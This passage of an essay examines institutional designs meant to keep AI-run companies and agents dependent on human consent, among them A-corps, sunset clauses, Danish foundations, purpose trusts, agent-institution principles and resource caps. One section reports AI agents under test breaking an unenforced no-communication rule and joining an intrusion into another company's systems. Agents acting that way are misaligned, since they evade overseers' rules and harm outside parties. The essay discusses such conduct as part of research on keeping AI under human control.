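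The point about visibility is good, because a government can't tax or close a company it can't find. The point about voting is weaker, because it holds only if votes keep their force, which people who warn of gradual disempowerment dispute. An owner has real power, since she can take out the profits and wind the company up. But the A-corp needs only one owner, who may want nothing from it except money. The design preserves the owner's influence but does little for the drivers or the neighbours.

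Two governments are considering laws of this kind. Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) describes a Delaware bill, due before the state legislature in January 2027, for companies with an AI manager and no directors or staff. Each would need a member to provide its capital, but the member could be another company. Bayern's mutual-ownership trick might work here too, unless the final law requires the chain of ownership to end with a person.

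Mint's *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* reports that Argentina's President Milei described companies that could have human shareholders but wouldn't need them. But CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that the bill itself requires a human administrator to oversee operations. This requirement gives people little influence if the company can replace an administrator who objects with someone who will sign anything for a small fee. An administrator who could lose a professional licence for approving something unlawful would have a stronger reason to refuse.

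### Permission that runs out

A sunset clause ends an institution on a set date unless somebody votes to renew it. This looks promising under the design rule, because the institution repeatedly needs consent that only legislators or voters can give.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and 36 American states had one by 1981. Richard Kearney reported in *Sunset* (1990) that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended theirs, often because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies.

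Texas has kept its sunset system, which typically reviews an agency every twelve years. By the sunset commission's count, the legislature has abolished about 40 agencies since 1977 and moved the work of about 50 more to other bodies. It has continued roughly four in five of the agencies reviewed, often with changes to how they work. Most of the agencies it closed were small, so these counts overstate how much of the government has ended. Lewis found that temporary agencies were much more likely to end, but those agencies had a limited job, and a sunset clause is a weaker measure when the job is permanent.

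Legislators find it difficult to let a large agency expire. In 2009 the Texas legislature ended its regular session without passing a bill to continue the state's transport department. Nobody wanted the state to be without one, so the governor called a special session and legislators extended the department's life. An AI-run institution that managed the electricity supply would be just as difficult to let expire. A sunset clause works best when people could do without the institution or the law provides a ready replacement.

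The renewal also has to involve a human decision. If an AI system reviews thousands of expiring permits and legislators approve whatever it recommends, the institution needs their signatures but doesn't depend on their judgement.

### Purposes fixed in a charter

Another approach is to write an institution's purpose into a charter and give control to people who must uphold it. Denmark has done this for more than a century with industrial foundations, which own or control companies such as Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A founder permanently transfers shares to the foundation, which has no owners. Its board follows the charter and often chooses its own successors.

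In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that companies owned by industrial foundations borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer than comparable companies. This is probably partly because a foundation can refuse a takeover that ordinary shareholders would accept.

This is good evidence that a charter can help a company last, but not that it can keep the company dependent on people. A foundation removes the owners who might have sold or closed the company. In that respect it resembles Bayern's memberless company, except that Danish law requires a human board. Some charters make the company's stability a purpose. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for example, must provide a stable basis for its companies' business as well as support science and humanitarian causes.

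The foundation's board has real power over Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation. The foundation's own chair took over the company's board, and patients and staff had no vote on these changes.

How firmly a charter binds an institution also depends on the procedure for changing it. The Carlsberg Foundation's charter once required it to own more than half of the brewer's shares. In 2007 the foundation changed the charter so that it could keep control with a smaller stake, which let Carlsberg issue new shares to pay for a large takeover. In Denmark a public authority has to approve such changes, so a foundation can't drop an inconvenient purpose on its own.

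The AI developer Anthropic uses a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a stated aim rather than to benefit particular people. Its trustees own no shares in the company but have the right to choose a majority of its directors. They are supposed to balance the shareholders' interests against those of everyone the company's AI might affect. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presents this as a safeguard in case the experiment goes wrong. By the design rule it is a weakness, because it lets the people the trust is meant to restrain rewrite it.

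Formal control can also fail when no one has rewritten the rules. In November 2023 the board of the charity that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI needed its staff more than it needed the board's approval. That dependence protected the staff, who weren't necessarily acting for the public that the charity was supposed to serve.

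### Rules for institutions made up of AI agents

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, proposes seven principles for institutions in which AI agents work together, and three of them matter most here:

- Those with authority must explain their decisions, and others must be able to challenge them.
- People must set the institution's purposes and decide which risks are acceptable, while agents may choose their methods.
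- People must monitor how agents respond to the rules and revise the rules when they have unintended effects.

Another principle is that reviewers should be independent. Törnberg recommends choosing them from different operators and, where possible, different model families, because copies of one model tend to share mistakes.

The principle of human direction describes the result that the design rule is meant to secure, but it doesn't explain why an institution that no longer needed people would keep accepting their direction. Törnberg's opening example shows how far agents can depart from a stated rule. In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work in isolation during security tests. Nothing enforced the rule against communicating, so they could break it without having to rewrite it. They found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the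 systems of another company, Hugging Face.

Törnberg presents the principles as proposals to test by giving similar groups of agents the same tasks under different rules. He also runs MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents, where agents' operators earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers. The journal applies five of the principles, but not human direction. A useful experiment would require a person's approval for certain decisions, leave agents an easy way around that requirement, and see which groups use it.

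### An economy that aims at enough

All these measures apply to particular institutions. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that the economy's goal also has to change. They think AI developed in an economy that aims at endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing, and that a future superintelligence might treat people as resources for further expansion.

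Part of their argument is that developers in such an economy would be training AI to pursue exponential growth. This doesn't seem to follow, because developers can train a model to answer questions honestly, whatever their investors want. The argument is stronger if the model is perfectly obedient. If the parcel company's investors demand 20% growth a year and its AI manager does exactly what they ask, it may persuade people to order things they don't need and can't afford. Making the model more obedient would make this worse.

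O'Neill and colleagues want institutions to seek enough of several things, such as health, income and a stable climate, without maximising any one of them. They would turn the main AI laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits and cap the energy or computing that AI can use. A cap matters because efficiency alone may not reduce consumption. If data centres halve the electricity they need for each task but customers run three times as many tasks, total use rises by half.

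Caps limit how much energy and material an indifferent institution can take. Unlike the other proposals, they don't require the institution to need people. Not-for-profit ownership is less reliable: a government agency with no shareholders ran Robodebt, for example.

O'Neill and colleagues also prefer guaranteed jobs to a guaranteed income, because work gives people a sense of purpose. But if the employer could easily do without the work, workers would have little influence by threatening to stop.

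### Who writes the rules

Institutions help write the rules that bind them. Al Bayan's *لا بشر على كرسي المدير.. ديلاوير تختبر شركات يقودها الذكاء الاصطناعي بالكامل* reports that a Delaware official developed the state's plan with Norm AI, a firm that makes AI agents for running companies. Norm AI's knowledge may have improved the draft, but the firm also stands to gain if the law passes. Under a sunset clause, the law would expire after 36 months unless legislators extended it. By then, AI-run companies and their owners and suppliers could be lobbying for the extension.

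Something similar happened to the US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American goods. Its authority to make new loans lapsed in the summer of 2015, after opponents in Congress blocked renewal. Large exporters, including Boeing and General Electric, lobbied to restore that authority, and Congress did so in December.

Competition also rewards those who escape the rules. American states generally let the state where a company is registered set the rules for its internal affairs. Bayern points out that one permissive state would therefore be enough to make memberless companies possible. Countries compete too, and a spokesperson told CNA that Argentina wants to attract automated companies.

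How much competition matters depends on how much a rule handicaps the firms that follow it. If one firm grows by 8% a year under the rule and a rival of the same size escapes it and grows by 10%, the rival will be twice as large after about 38 years, which leaves time to close the loophole. But a rule requiring a person to approve every share trade would drive a high-frequency trading firm out of business almost at once.

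The proposals differ in how well they can answer these two problems.

| Proposal | If institutions help to write the rules | If rivals escape the rules |
|---|---|---|
| A-corps | Public records show who owns what, but owners can still lobby for weaker duties | Banks and customers can refuse to deal with unregistered agents |
| Sunset clauses | The institution ends by default, so its supporters have to win every vote | No answer if companies can move to places that offer permanent permission |
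| Foundations and trusts | A public authority can have the power to block changes to the charter | Danish experience suggests that a fixed purpose need not put a company out of business |
| Törnberg's principles | Appeals and regular revision can expose abuses, if somebody outside has the power to act | No direct answer |
| Resource caps | Inspectors can measure use, but large users will lobby for a higher limit | A cap binds every firm in a country, but firms can move abroad |

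Arbel and colleagues offer the most practical answer to escape by putting duties on whoever deals with the company. They would make businesses check an AI agent's registration, and perhaps share liability for any harm it causes if they don't. A country could use the same method to require either a human owner with real power to close the company or a licence that its voters renew. It could then deny bank accounts and enforceable contracts to companies that had neither, wherever they were registered.

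This works only while the companies want what the country controls. The parcel company can't leave because its customers live in the town, but a company that sells computing to other AI-run companies could move abroad and lose very little.
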